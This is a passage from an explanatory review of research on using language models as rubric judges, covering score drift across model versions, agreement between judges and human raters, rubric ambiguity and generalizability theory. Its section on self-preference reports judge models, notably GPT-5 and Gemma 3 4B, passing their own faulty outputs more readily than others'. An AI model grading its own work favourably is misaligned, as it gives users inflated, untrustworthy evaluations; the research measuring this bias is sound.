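$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the part of a judge's error that varies between runs, so replication "sharpens a biased estimate", as Sunkavalli puts it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human scores on average, and the size of its error also differed from essay to essay. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 243 points after averaging three runs. If its scores varied between runs by 43 points, the average for the audit's judges, averaging nine runs would cut that variation to 14 points but lower the typical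 error only from about 246 points for a single run to 242.

The human scores for these essays came from online correction platforms that give no information about individual raters, so lenient raters may account for part of the 189 points. The English essays in the audit are a better check because two trained raters marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while all 11 judges in this part of the audit scored 12% to 31% of the range below the raters.

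Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority verdict of three runs, instead of a single verdict, raised accuracy on the yes/no task by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. This is compatible with the audit, because a vote can correct errors that the judge makes in only some runs, but not errors it makes every time. Llama's accuracy after voting was still only 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

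They also advise against setting the temperature to zero, because accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points when they did. These drops are no larger than the ordinary standard deviation between runs for the same judge, so they are a poor reason to avoid that setting.

When one judge compares two prompts, a constant bias lowers both averages equally, so it matters mainly to users with a fixed cut-off, such as the property manager's score of 4. But if the judge is stricter with one prompt's style than with the other's, more runs only make the user more confident in the wrong prompt.

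In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found an even wider gap between consistency and accuracy. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
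| Average score compared with humans | 23 points too high | 10 points too high |

Llama was more consistent but less accurate than the other judge. On mathematics questions, its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03). Disagreement among the human raters does not explain this, because the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967.

That is unusually high for human ratings. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and many may have been so wrong that everyone marked them down. The judges' consistency may reflect a low temperature setting, which Tiwari does not report. Neither judge is close to current models, but the pattern matches the study by Norman and colleagues, in which the most repeatable judge was also the worst.

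### When a newer version replaces the judge

A user who repeats an evaluation after several months may get a different judge. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. The last column gives the quadratic-weighted kappa between the judge's scores and the human scores.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with humans, older and newer |
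|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

All five changes in the average were larger than chance could plausibly explain. The judge's agreement with humans also changed in four of the five pairs. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that a new version would change how strict the judge was without changing its agreement with humans, which would have made the change hard to notice.

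Even within one model family, it is hard to predict whether a new version will grade more leniently or more strictly. Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter, so a user cannot apply the same correction after every update. A newer version may also agree less with people, as Sonnet 4.6 did.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 133 points out of 1,000 would be about 0.5 points. Two prompts that average 4.2 and 3.8 differ by only 0.4 points, and that difference might decide which one a user puts into production. If the property manager scores one prompt's summaries in spring and another's in autumn, and the provider replaces the judge in between, the new judge alone could produce a gap of that size or hide a real one. Scoring more summaries would not help, because the shift affects the whole autumn batch.

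When the judge changes, as when the rubric changes, the remedy is to rescore the saved summaries so that the same judge has scored both batches. This may have to be the new judge, because the old one can become unavailable. Sunkavalli's account lost access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the study's Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

Users can detect most shifts of this kind by scoring a small set of saved outputs with both versions. Using 20 essays would reveal four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Twenty are enough because both versions score the same essays, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. Reliably detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions would require about 100 essays.

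Sunkavalli used one hosting platform for all the judges, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts. The audit also covered only essay marking. Shifts on another rubric could be much larger or smaller, and users would have to measure them on their own outputs.

### Repeating a study with new raters

One person's second set of ratings can differ from the first. Repeating a whole study with different people is a harder test of reproducibility. In the ReproHum project, partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology. The organisers select one experiment and one criterion for each laboratory and supply the original materials, including any clarifications from the original researchers.

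Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, describe how such projects measure success. They compare single scores with a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, written CV\*, and sets of scores with correlations. They also count how many of the original findings, such as "system A beats system B", the repeat confirms. For $n$ studies that produced a score with mean $\bar{x}$,

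$$\text{CV}^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{\bar{x}}$$

where $s^*$ is an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation. With one original study and one repeat, this is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean.

*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated part of a 2020 study of fact-checking explanations. Three doctoral students ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by coverage, meaning whether an explanation included all the important points. Fact-checkers wrote one explanation, a model trained only to write explanations produced another, and a model trained both to write explanations and to judge whether claims were true produced the third. The students could give ties, and 1 was the best rank.

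| Source of the explanation | Average rank, original | Average rank, repeat | CV\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.48 | 1.58 | 6.5 |
| Model trained on both tasks | 1.68 | 1.83 | 8.5 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.89 | 2.03 | 7.1 |

The repeat evaluation ranked the three sources in the same order, and the gap between the two models barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20. Agreement between individual raters was low both times, with an alpha of 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat. One of the new raters ranked the model trained on both tasks above the fact-checkers. People who disagree about individual explanations can therefore still reproduce the average ranking, although three sources would end up in the same order by chance one time in six.

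All three averages were worse in the repeat, which can happen when raters give fewer ties, even if they think just as well of the explanations. Without ties, the three ranks for a claim add up to 6, and ties lower this total. The averages add up to 5.05 in the original and 5.44 in the repeat, so the new raters must have given fewer ties. CV\* counts this difference in the use of ties as a failure to reproduce the scores.

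CV\* also depends on where the scale starts. If the ranks had run from 0 to 2 instead of from 1 to 3, the fact-checkers' averages would have been 0.48 and 0.58, and CV\* would have risen from 6.5 to about 19 without any change in the raters' opinions. The share of findings that the repeat confirms is more informative for someone choosing between systems. Here, the repeat confirmed the order of all three pairs.

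Lorandi and Belz report that human evaluations very rarely achieve an average CV\* below 5, and the 7.4 in this study is consistent with that. When they regenerated the outputs of several text generation systems and scored them again with automatic metrics, CV\* averaged 1.2 for one set of results and 1.4 for another. All 31 comparisons between systems gave the same result as before, but many scores differed slightly from the originals, even though the original researchers had shared their code and models.

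### What keeps a ranking stable

Repeating a human study many times is expensive, so Riley, Deutsch and colleagues simulated the repeats in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could draw many smaller studies from the same ratings.

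Their measure, stable ranking probability, is how often a second study preserves the direction of every significant difference in the first. If system A is significantly better than B in the first study, and C is significantly better than D, the second has to place both A above B and C above D. The researchers chose such a strict measure because some systems were so much better than others that almost any study would have ranked them correctly.

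Their strongest recommendation is to have the same rater assess every system's output for a given document. Suppose two prompts produce equally good contract summaries that deserve an average of 4.0, and one rater scores 0.3 points too high while another scores 0.3 too low. If the lenient rater scores 70% of the first prompt's summaries and 30% of the second's, the averages will be 4.12 and 3.88. If each rater instead scores both prompts' summaries of the same contracts, the rater's bias shifts both averages equally and the gap disappears. This also cancels the bias of a rater who is strict only about certain contracts.

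Riley and colleagues also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, so that one person's habits don't dominate the result. They only weakly recommend adjusting scores afterwards for each rater's average and spread, because this helped most in studies that didn't follow their other recommendations.

For a fixed budget, they advise collecting one rating per translation and covering more documents. A second rating of the same translation reduces only the noise from raters, while rating a new document also makes the result depend less on which documents were chosen. The choice of documents can have a large effect. For English–Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. The best balance may differ when untrained raters apply a vaguer criterion than translation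 errors.

Stable ranking probability can be misleadingly high for small evaluations. If the first study finds no significant differences, the pair of studies counts as stable whatever the second one finds. A property manager who compares two prompts on five contracts could get a perfect score because five contracts are too few to tell the prompts apart.

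## Do different judge models agree, and are they right when they do?

A user who doubts one judge's scores can run another model on the same rubric. Current judges agree with each other about as well as people do. Their agreement is weak evidence that they applied a criterion as its author meant it, because different models often interpret the text the same way and make the same mistakes.

### Two judges and 2,793 verdicts

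In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for rubric-based evaluation and use it to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. Both models judged reports by three AI research assistants on 65 questions about AI. Experienced researchers had written 931 yes/no criteria for these questions, so each judge gave 2,793 verdicts, one per criterion for each assistant.

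The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.532. Agreement was lowest on criteria that the researchers had marked as nice to have (74.2%, kappa 0.477) and reached about 81% on the more important ones. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts on criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, compared with 21.5% overall. These categories are rough, because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword.

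About half of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in the other 148. Gemini therefore gave 304 more passes, which made at least 304 disagreements unavoidable. The remaining 296 concerned which reports deserved the passes.

The difference in strictness also varied by system, which changed the gaps between the systems' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's average score was higher than Sonnet's by 0.151 for OpenAI's system, 0.118 for Google's and 0.039 for xAI's. As a result, OpenAI's lead over xAI was 0.041 with Sonnet as the judge and 0.153 with Gemini. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they gave the same full ranking on only 15 of the 65 individual questions (23%), compared with about 17% expected by chance.

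Agreement also depends on the task. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three sets of outputs with human scores. Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was 0.577 for news summaries, 0.659 for replies in conversations and 0.375 for medical answers from HealthBench. The figure for medical answers is close to the rough estimate of 0.36 for physicians marking HealthBench answers.

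### Judges that score their own outputs

Two judges may also disagree because one of them wrote the output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another's outputs. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

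On the coding tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, but that ratio compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the 12 ratios were clearly above 1.

Better models make subtler mistakes, which could be harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared outputs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. This control doesn't rule out a model-specific blind spot. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write faulty code and then, as a judge, miss the fault for the same reason. Such a blind spot would also inflate the score, but it wouldn't mean that the model favours its own style.

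On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4 to 5 points higher out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Llama models showed no such preference. These figures are less certain because Pombal and colleagues had no verdicts known to be correct for HealthBench, so they used the majority vote of five judges, sometimes including the one being tested. GPT-5 was not among the five, so some of its extra points could come from cases where it was right and the majority was wrong. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

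Self-preference matters less to a user who compares two prompts on one model, since it should raise both averages by a similar amount. It matters more to a property manager who is choosing between two companies' models and uses one of them as the judge. Majority votes across model families reduced the bias in the study but did not remove it.

### When the rubric does not determine a winner

Judges can also differ because the rubric leaves something for them to decide. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while Answer B picks one option and stays within 12 words. The rubric lists all four qualities as criteria without specifying how much each counts, so the winner depends on the weights, as it did for the two rental summaries.

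They call it *silent value completion* when a judge names a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption that the verdict needs. To formalise this, let $x$ hold the difference between A and B on each criterion, and let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

$$\min_{w \in W} w^\top x > 0$$

so that A comes out ahead under every allowed weighting.

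Their benchmark consists of simple tasks whose criteria a program can check. In one case, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes both required pieces of working but exceeds the nine-word limit, while the other keeps to the limit but omits a required piece. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, 200 such conflicts, each with the answers in both orders. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations (44.0%). In 119 of the 400 (29.8%), it did so without stating any assumption about how the criteria were weighted. Its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time, so it had not overlooked the conflict.

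When instructed to withhold a verdict if each answer was better in some respect, GPT-6.1-sol named no winner in any of the 400 presentations. It handled all 400 control cases correctly, so it was not withholding a verdict in every case. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, but the results differed so much that the other prompt's lack of this rule is the most likely cause.

Smaller models without reasoning had trouble following even an explicit rule. Pan and colleagues gave six of them the correct criterion results and forbade them to count which answer won more criteria. The models still chose winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the two answers were swapped, it chose the one that won more criteria.

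Counting criteria is a reasonable default for a user who needs a winner, as one who asks which summary is better overall probably does. But nobody recorded the default, which makes the result harder to reproduce. Another judge may use a different default, and the user may not realise that every criterion had the same weight. Scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores with stated weights avoids the problem.

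Stated weights don't help if the judge and the user score the individual criteria differently. The same study tested how much such differences can matter, using data from people who compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then gave an overall preference. The researchers applied a fixed rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With a person's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). With the average criterion scores of three other people, it contradicted the preference in 780 (28.8%).

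The 0.6% probably understates the error, because someone who already prefers an answer may score it higher on every criterion to match. Still, both calculations used the same rule and criterion names, and other people's scores led to the wrong winner more than a quarter of the time. A judge model likewise substitutes its own scores for the user's.

### One reading of an ambiguous word

A single criterion can also leave a choice open. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with a blurred boundary. In the rental example, "clear" is ambiguous because it could mean clear to the tenant or clear to the property manager. "Short" is vague because everyone knows what it means but not the exact length at which a text stops being short. *Ambiguity collapse* occurs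 when a model adopts one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to settle it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on a meaning, as people do all the time. They argue that models differ from people in three ways. One model applies its choice to an enormous number of cases, users tend to treat its output as a final answer instead of one opinion, and there is often no identifiable author or procedure through which to contest the choice. They cite an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", a term whose meaning a committee might have debated for weeks.

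The paper is a conceptual argument with illustrations and does not measure how often collapse occurs. Two of the risks it lists apply directly to user-written rubrics. The first, "normative smuggling", is that a model may replace the user's reasons with its own value judgement and present the result as neutral. The second, "monoculture", is that different models may resolve the same term in the same way.

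Monoculture is the harder of the two to notice. Gara's nine models split over which government "the regime" in Syria referred to, and that split exposed the ambiguity. If all nine had applied the term to the same government, the scores would have looked reliable and nobody would have had a reason to reread the definition.

### Literal criteria and unwritten conventions

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three inexpensive language models and Jev, a classifier that chooses among permitted answers without writing any text, on seven sets of outputs with graded human scores. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores. Average weighted kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and people. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may reach the same interpretation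 because they have only the text, while human raters also know things that nobody wrote down.

Judges and raters differed most on essays by school pupils learning English. One level of the grammar criterion reads "Some errors in grammar and usage." The raters had trained on essays by such learners, so they knew roughly how many errors are normal. The judges had no such comparison and scored grammar between one and two levels lower than the raters did, matching the human score on at most 19% of essays. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, raising every score on these essays by one level, across all the criteria, increased exact matches from 30% to 60%. The raters matched one another 51% of the time.

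Another comparison used the same definition of an engaging reply for two collections of conversations. In one, raters gave the top level 59% of the time, and the judges scored about a level too low. In the other, raters gave it 35% of the time, and the judges were at most 0.3 levels too low. The raters apparently judged how "interesting" a reply was relative to others in the same collection, though the definition doesn't mention comparing replies.

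The judges sometimes followed the rubric's wording better than the human raters did. For example, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that SD cards need no power supply. The judges did not assign that level and cited the false claim. So when judges disagree with human labels, the judges are not always wrong, although a user as tolerant as the raters would still find these scores too harsh.

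Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory. They inferred the unwritten conventions from the judges' errors and did not run an experiment that gave judges the missing information. Similar training data or a general tendency to avoid top scores could produce the same pattern. Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, fits the explanation poorly because it was given the same essay criteria and matched the human scores about as often as the raters matched one another. It differed from the other judges on three of the seven criteria that the researchers used to illustrate the pattern.

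The judges' errors were far from independent. The researchers checked how the three language models had judged the 84 outputs on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The models had given the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been unrelated to Jev's. Human raters disagreed with one another on many of these outputs, so some of the supposed errors were probably defensible. But a user who asks another model to confirm a judgment will often not get an independent opinion.

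### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

Disagreement between judges seems useful for improving a rubric, because a clause that splits five judges may have several readings, and rewriting it should help. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting such clauses makes judges agree more and, separately, whether it brings their judgments closer to people's.

They broke the rubrics for the three sets of outputs into 75 clauses and ran the five judges on a fifth of the data. For each clause, they counted how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. They selected the clauses with the most disagreement under each quality, up to five and never more than half of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause using the outputs the judges had disagreed on, the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or failed. This process used no human scores.

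Almost any edit that adds examples or context might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control. The model that rewrote the 23 selected clauses also rewrote 23 others, drawn at random from the rest, under the same instructions. All five judges then scored the remaining outputs under two versions of the rubric, one with each set of rewrites. Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

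| Outputs | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR (conversation replies) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

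On the news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses made the judges agree more with one another, but rewriting other clauses did not. The judges' agreement with the expert raters, measured by Kendall's tau, did not detectably change. The interval allows an improvement of at most 0.021 over the starting value of 0.501.

Neither of the other datasets met the standard for alpha. On HealthBench, the rewriting had little chance to work because the five edited criteria covered only 15% of the scored cases. Agreement with physicians fell on that dataset, but the drop was no longer significant after correction for nine tests.

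The control shows that not every rewrite raises agreement. Examples can't explain the result, since more of the control clauses received them (16, against 12). However, the comparison is uneven because the judges already agreed more on the control clauses, which left less room for improvement. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the five judges, so it may have produced wording that those three interpreted similarly.

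On all three datasets, the judges agreed with human raters less after the contested clauses were rewritten than after the control clauses were. The differences were small (0.022, 0.007 and 0.012) and every interval included zero, so this is only weak evidence that rewriting the contested clauses reduced the judges' agreement with the raters.

This is probably because the editor could not tell which reading the raters held. Suppose three judges fail a rental summary on "clear" because it leaves out the deposit, while two pass it because it is short and plain. If an editor redefines "clear" as "short and free of jargon", all five will pass it. That result is right for a tenant who wanted a short, plain summary, but wrong for a property manager who wanted the deposit included. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find such clauses, and a small set of human labels or the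 raters' original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

Judges can also agree on a verdict that no reading of the criterion supports. In a preliminary check, one medical criterion required that the answer ask the user no follow-up questions, but the test answer consisted only of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanation correctly stated that the answer failed, but its verdict was "met". GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer.

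### Why averaging judges does not close the gap

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate noise from a difference in standards. Five judge models and three people scored every answer in a set of responses to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair of scorers. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates how well the average of very many judges would correlate with the average of very many people.

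| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Estimate for large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.83 |

Judges agreed with each other about as much as people did on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, but much less with people. If judges and people had applied the same standard with the same amount of noise, all three correlations for a criterion would have been similar. The estimate in the last column uses a standard correction for noise:

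$$r_{\text{panels}} = \frac{r_{\text{judge, person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{two judges}} \times r_{\text{two people}}}}$$

If each judge's scores consist of a part common to all judges plus independent noise, and likewise for people, averaging removes the noise and leaves the common part. On linguistic acceptability, the judges' common part would correlate with people's at only 0.58, so adding more judges of this kind would not bring the panel's average into line with people's average. Mukherjee and colleagues also report that panels move towards the judges' shared standard rather than the human one.

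The researchers express the same comparison as angles. Two sets of scores that correlate perfectly are 0 degrees apart, and two uncorrelated sets are 90 degrees apart. To compare judges and people fairly, the researchers measured each judge and one held-out person against the average of the two remaining people. Judges were 11 degrees further from that average than the person was on linguistic acceptability, 9 degrees further on hallucinations, and only 4 degrees further on task quality.

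Task quality, which asked whether the output had met the constraints of the task, was the only criterion with a verifiable answer. The researchers' explanation is that people judge along several independent dimensions, while judge models' scores vary along a few shared ones. When the answer is verifiable, there is little else to weigh, so people and judge models converge. When a criterion is open, people also consider things like whether the advice is affordable or its emotional tone fits, which the judge models' scores hardly reflect.

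The contrast between factual and subjective criteria rests on one factual criterion. The study doesn't classify hallucinations as factual, which is debatable because many people would. The five judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind current models. Newer evidence from Han and Kim is consistent with the study's findings, but nobody has repeated the angle measurements with the strongest judges of late 2026.

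### What the user's own labels can settle

If five judges from different companies all pass a rental summary on "clear", the property manager learns that replacing one judge with another would probably not change the verdict. If they split, the wording or the summary is borderline and worth checking. Neither result shows what the manager meant by "clear", because the judges were never told. Other human raters wouldn't know either, and their disagreement with each other limits how closely any judge can match them.

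A few labels can supply it if they cover outputs on which the candidate meanings disagree. Suppose the manager's labels match the intended meaning 90% of the time, and the two candidate meanings are "short and plain" and "leaves no doubt about what each side owes". A short, plain summary that omits the deposit passes under the first meaning and fails under the second. One label on such a summary changes the odds between the meanings by a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and two labels that agree change them by a factor of 81. A label on a summary that is short, plain and complete doesn't change the odds, because it passes under both meanings.

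Disputes between judges are a good place to look for these outputs, but judges that share a misreading won't disagree, so the manager should also label some summaries on which the panel was unanimous. Some of these should be of middling quality, because a panel that is a whole level too strict, as the judges of the pupils' essays were, may still pass the best summaries and fail the worst.

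## How many rubrics, judges and runs does a stable result need?

A user who can make a thousand more judge calls could use them for repeat runs, other judge models or rubrics written by other people. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963 for psychological and educational tests, helps the user choose. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then predicts how dependable an average over any number of rubric writers, judges and runs would be.

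The theory distinguishes strictness from disagreement about particular outputs. A strict judge that takes half a point off every rental summary leaves the ranking unchanged, but a judge that takes half a point off only the summaries with bullet points can change it. Statisticians call this uneven effect a judge-by-output interaction. Rubric authors produce an author-by-output interaction when, for example, the property manager's rubric favours long summaries and the tenant's favours short ones.

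### Rankings and absolute scores

Let $\sigma^2_o$ be the variance between outputs that all authors and judges share. The interactions have variances $\sigma^2_{oa}$ (author by output) and $\sigma^2_{oj}$ (judge by output), and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remainder, mostly variation between runs. If $n_a$ authors' rubrics go to $n_j$ judges, and each judge runs $n_r$ times under each rubric, the error in a ranking based on the averages is

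$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{oa}}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{oj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_a n_j n_r}$$

The coefficient for rankings, called the generalizability coefficient, is then

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

It is roughly the expected correlation between these averages and those from a new set of authors, judges and runs of the same size.

The coefficient for absolute scores, called the dependability coefficient, also counts differences in strictness between authors ($\sigma^2_a$) and between judges ($\sigma^2_j$) as error:

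$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_o}{\sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_a}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j}}$$

The full version adds a term for judges that are strict only under certain rubrics. The tenant, who reads only the top-ranked summary, needs the coefficient for rankings, while the property manager, who sends out every summary that scores 4 or more, needs the one for absolute scores. When judges are the only source of error that the study varied, the strict form of the intraclass correlation is the dependability coefficient for a single judge.

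### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, several people write rubrics for the same rental summaries, and several judges score every summary under every rubric. The variance components are invented and add up to 1: 0.50 for outputs, 0.30 for author by output, 0.12 for judge by output, and 0.08 for the run-to-run remainder.

| Design | Error variance | Coefficient for rankings |
|---|---|---|
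| One author, one judge, one run | 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One author, one judge, ten runs | 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.008 = 0.428 | 0.54 |
| Five authors, one judge, one run | 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.016 = 0.196 | 0.72 |
| Five authors, three judges, one run | 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.005 = 0.105 | 0.83 |

Using ten runs takes twice as many judge calls as using five authors but raises the coefficient much less, because extra runs reduce only the smallest variance component. With a single author, no number of judges or runs could raise the coefficient above $0.50/(0.50+0.30)$, or 0.625. If judges also differed in strictness, with a variance of 0.10, the coefficient for absolute scores in the simplest design would be $0.50/1.10$, or 0.45, while the coefficient for rankings would stay at 0.50.

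A check that only repeats runs misses most of this error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for language researchers, shows this with simulated scores for 120 requests by learners of English. Four prompt wordings and three models each produce five runs. Krippendorff's alpha between runs is typically 0.93, which looks excellent, but with one prompt and one model the coefficient is 0.74 for rankings and 0.67 for absolute scores.

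Five runs raise the figure only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls raise it to 0.84 with four prompts on one model, and to 0.88 with two prompts on each of two models. Kishore chose the variance components before generating the data, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

### One user or all users

In the invented example, the authors are a sample from a wider group, and anyone else's rubric would have been an equally acceptable choice. Statisticians call such a source random. This suits a company that wants to rank summaries for all its customers, but it does not suit a property manager who wants to know which summaries meet the manager's own standard. For the manager, the author is fixed, because nobody else's rubric would be an acceptable substitute. The author-by-output variance then counts as signal, and one judge and one run give

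$$\frac{0.50 + 0.30}{0.50 + 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.08} = 0.80$$

Three judges with one run each would give 0.92. The same data therefore look unreliable (0.50) if the result is meant for all users and fairly reliable (0.80) if it is meant for one. Both figures are correct, but a company that advertised its tool as "80% reliable" would mislead a tenant who took the manager's scores as a general judgment of the summaries.

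Users' tastes can differ enough to justify treating the variation in scores due to a rubric's author as signal. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the one without. A rubric averaged over all users could give very stable scores and still reward tables for people who dislike them.

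The 0.80 is probably too high, though, because the author-by-output variance of 0.30 includes chance variation in what the manager wrote, such as a forgotten criterion. If 0.10 of that variance would change when the manager wrote the rubric again, that part is error even for one user, and the coefficient falls to 0.70.

The choice between fixed and random matters just as much in real data. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) studied 30 American college students learning Chinese, who each wrote two stories from pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained raters and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. The table gives the coefficient for rankings with one rater or judge and one text per student.

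| Who scored | Type of text | Writing task fixed | Writing task random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Story | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| Humans | Email | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| Models | Story | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| Models | Email | 0.651 | 0.289 |

The coefficient predicts how closely another rater's ranking of the students would match, either on the same texts if the task is treated as fixed or on a different task of the same type if it is treated as random. Emails look more reliable than stories when the task is fixed and less reliable when it is random, because the students' ranking changed more between the two emails than between the two stories. Thirty students and two tasks of each type are too few for precise estimates, and the models are old, but the reversal follows from the calculation and doesn't depend on which models did the scoring.

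### Measured variance components

Estimating the judge's share takes more than one judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows what can go wrong with only one. Zhu built 210 short science answers from known statements, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge them. For the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes/no checklists, was 0.5223 when calculated from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 when calculated from the correct ones.

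A flawless judge would therefore also get 0.52, so the coefficient is not a measure of the judge. In Zhu's simulations, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, although the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%.

Lin varied the judge, using six combinations of model and reasoning effort to grade answers to 24 examination questions. The answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, differences in the judges' strictness for 0.2%, and the judge-by-answer interaction for 4.3%. Adding judges barely changed the average reliability, which was 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for panels of six. The least reliable pair reached 0.869. Most of the questions came with an official answer. The 95.6% includes variance between answers to different questions, so part of it presumably reflects how hard the questions were, which doesn't help anyone choose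 between two answers to the same question.

The agreement coefficient fell to 0.466 on the six of these questions whose source gave no scoring criteria. The judges disagreed no more than usual, but the answers' average scores were about five times closer together, which lowered the coefficient.

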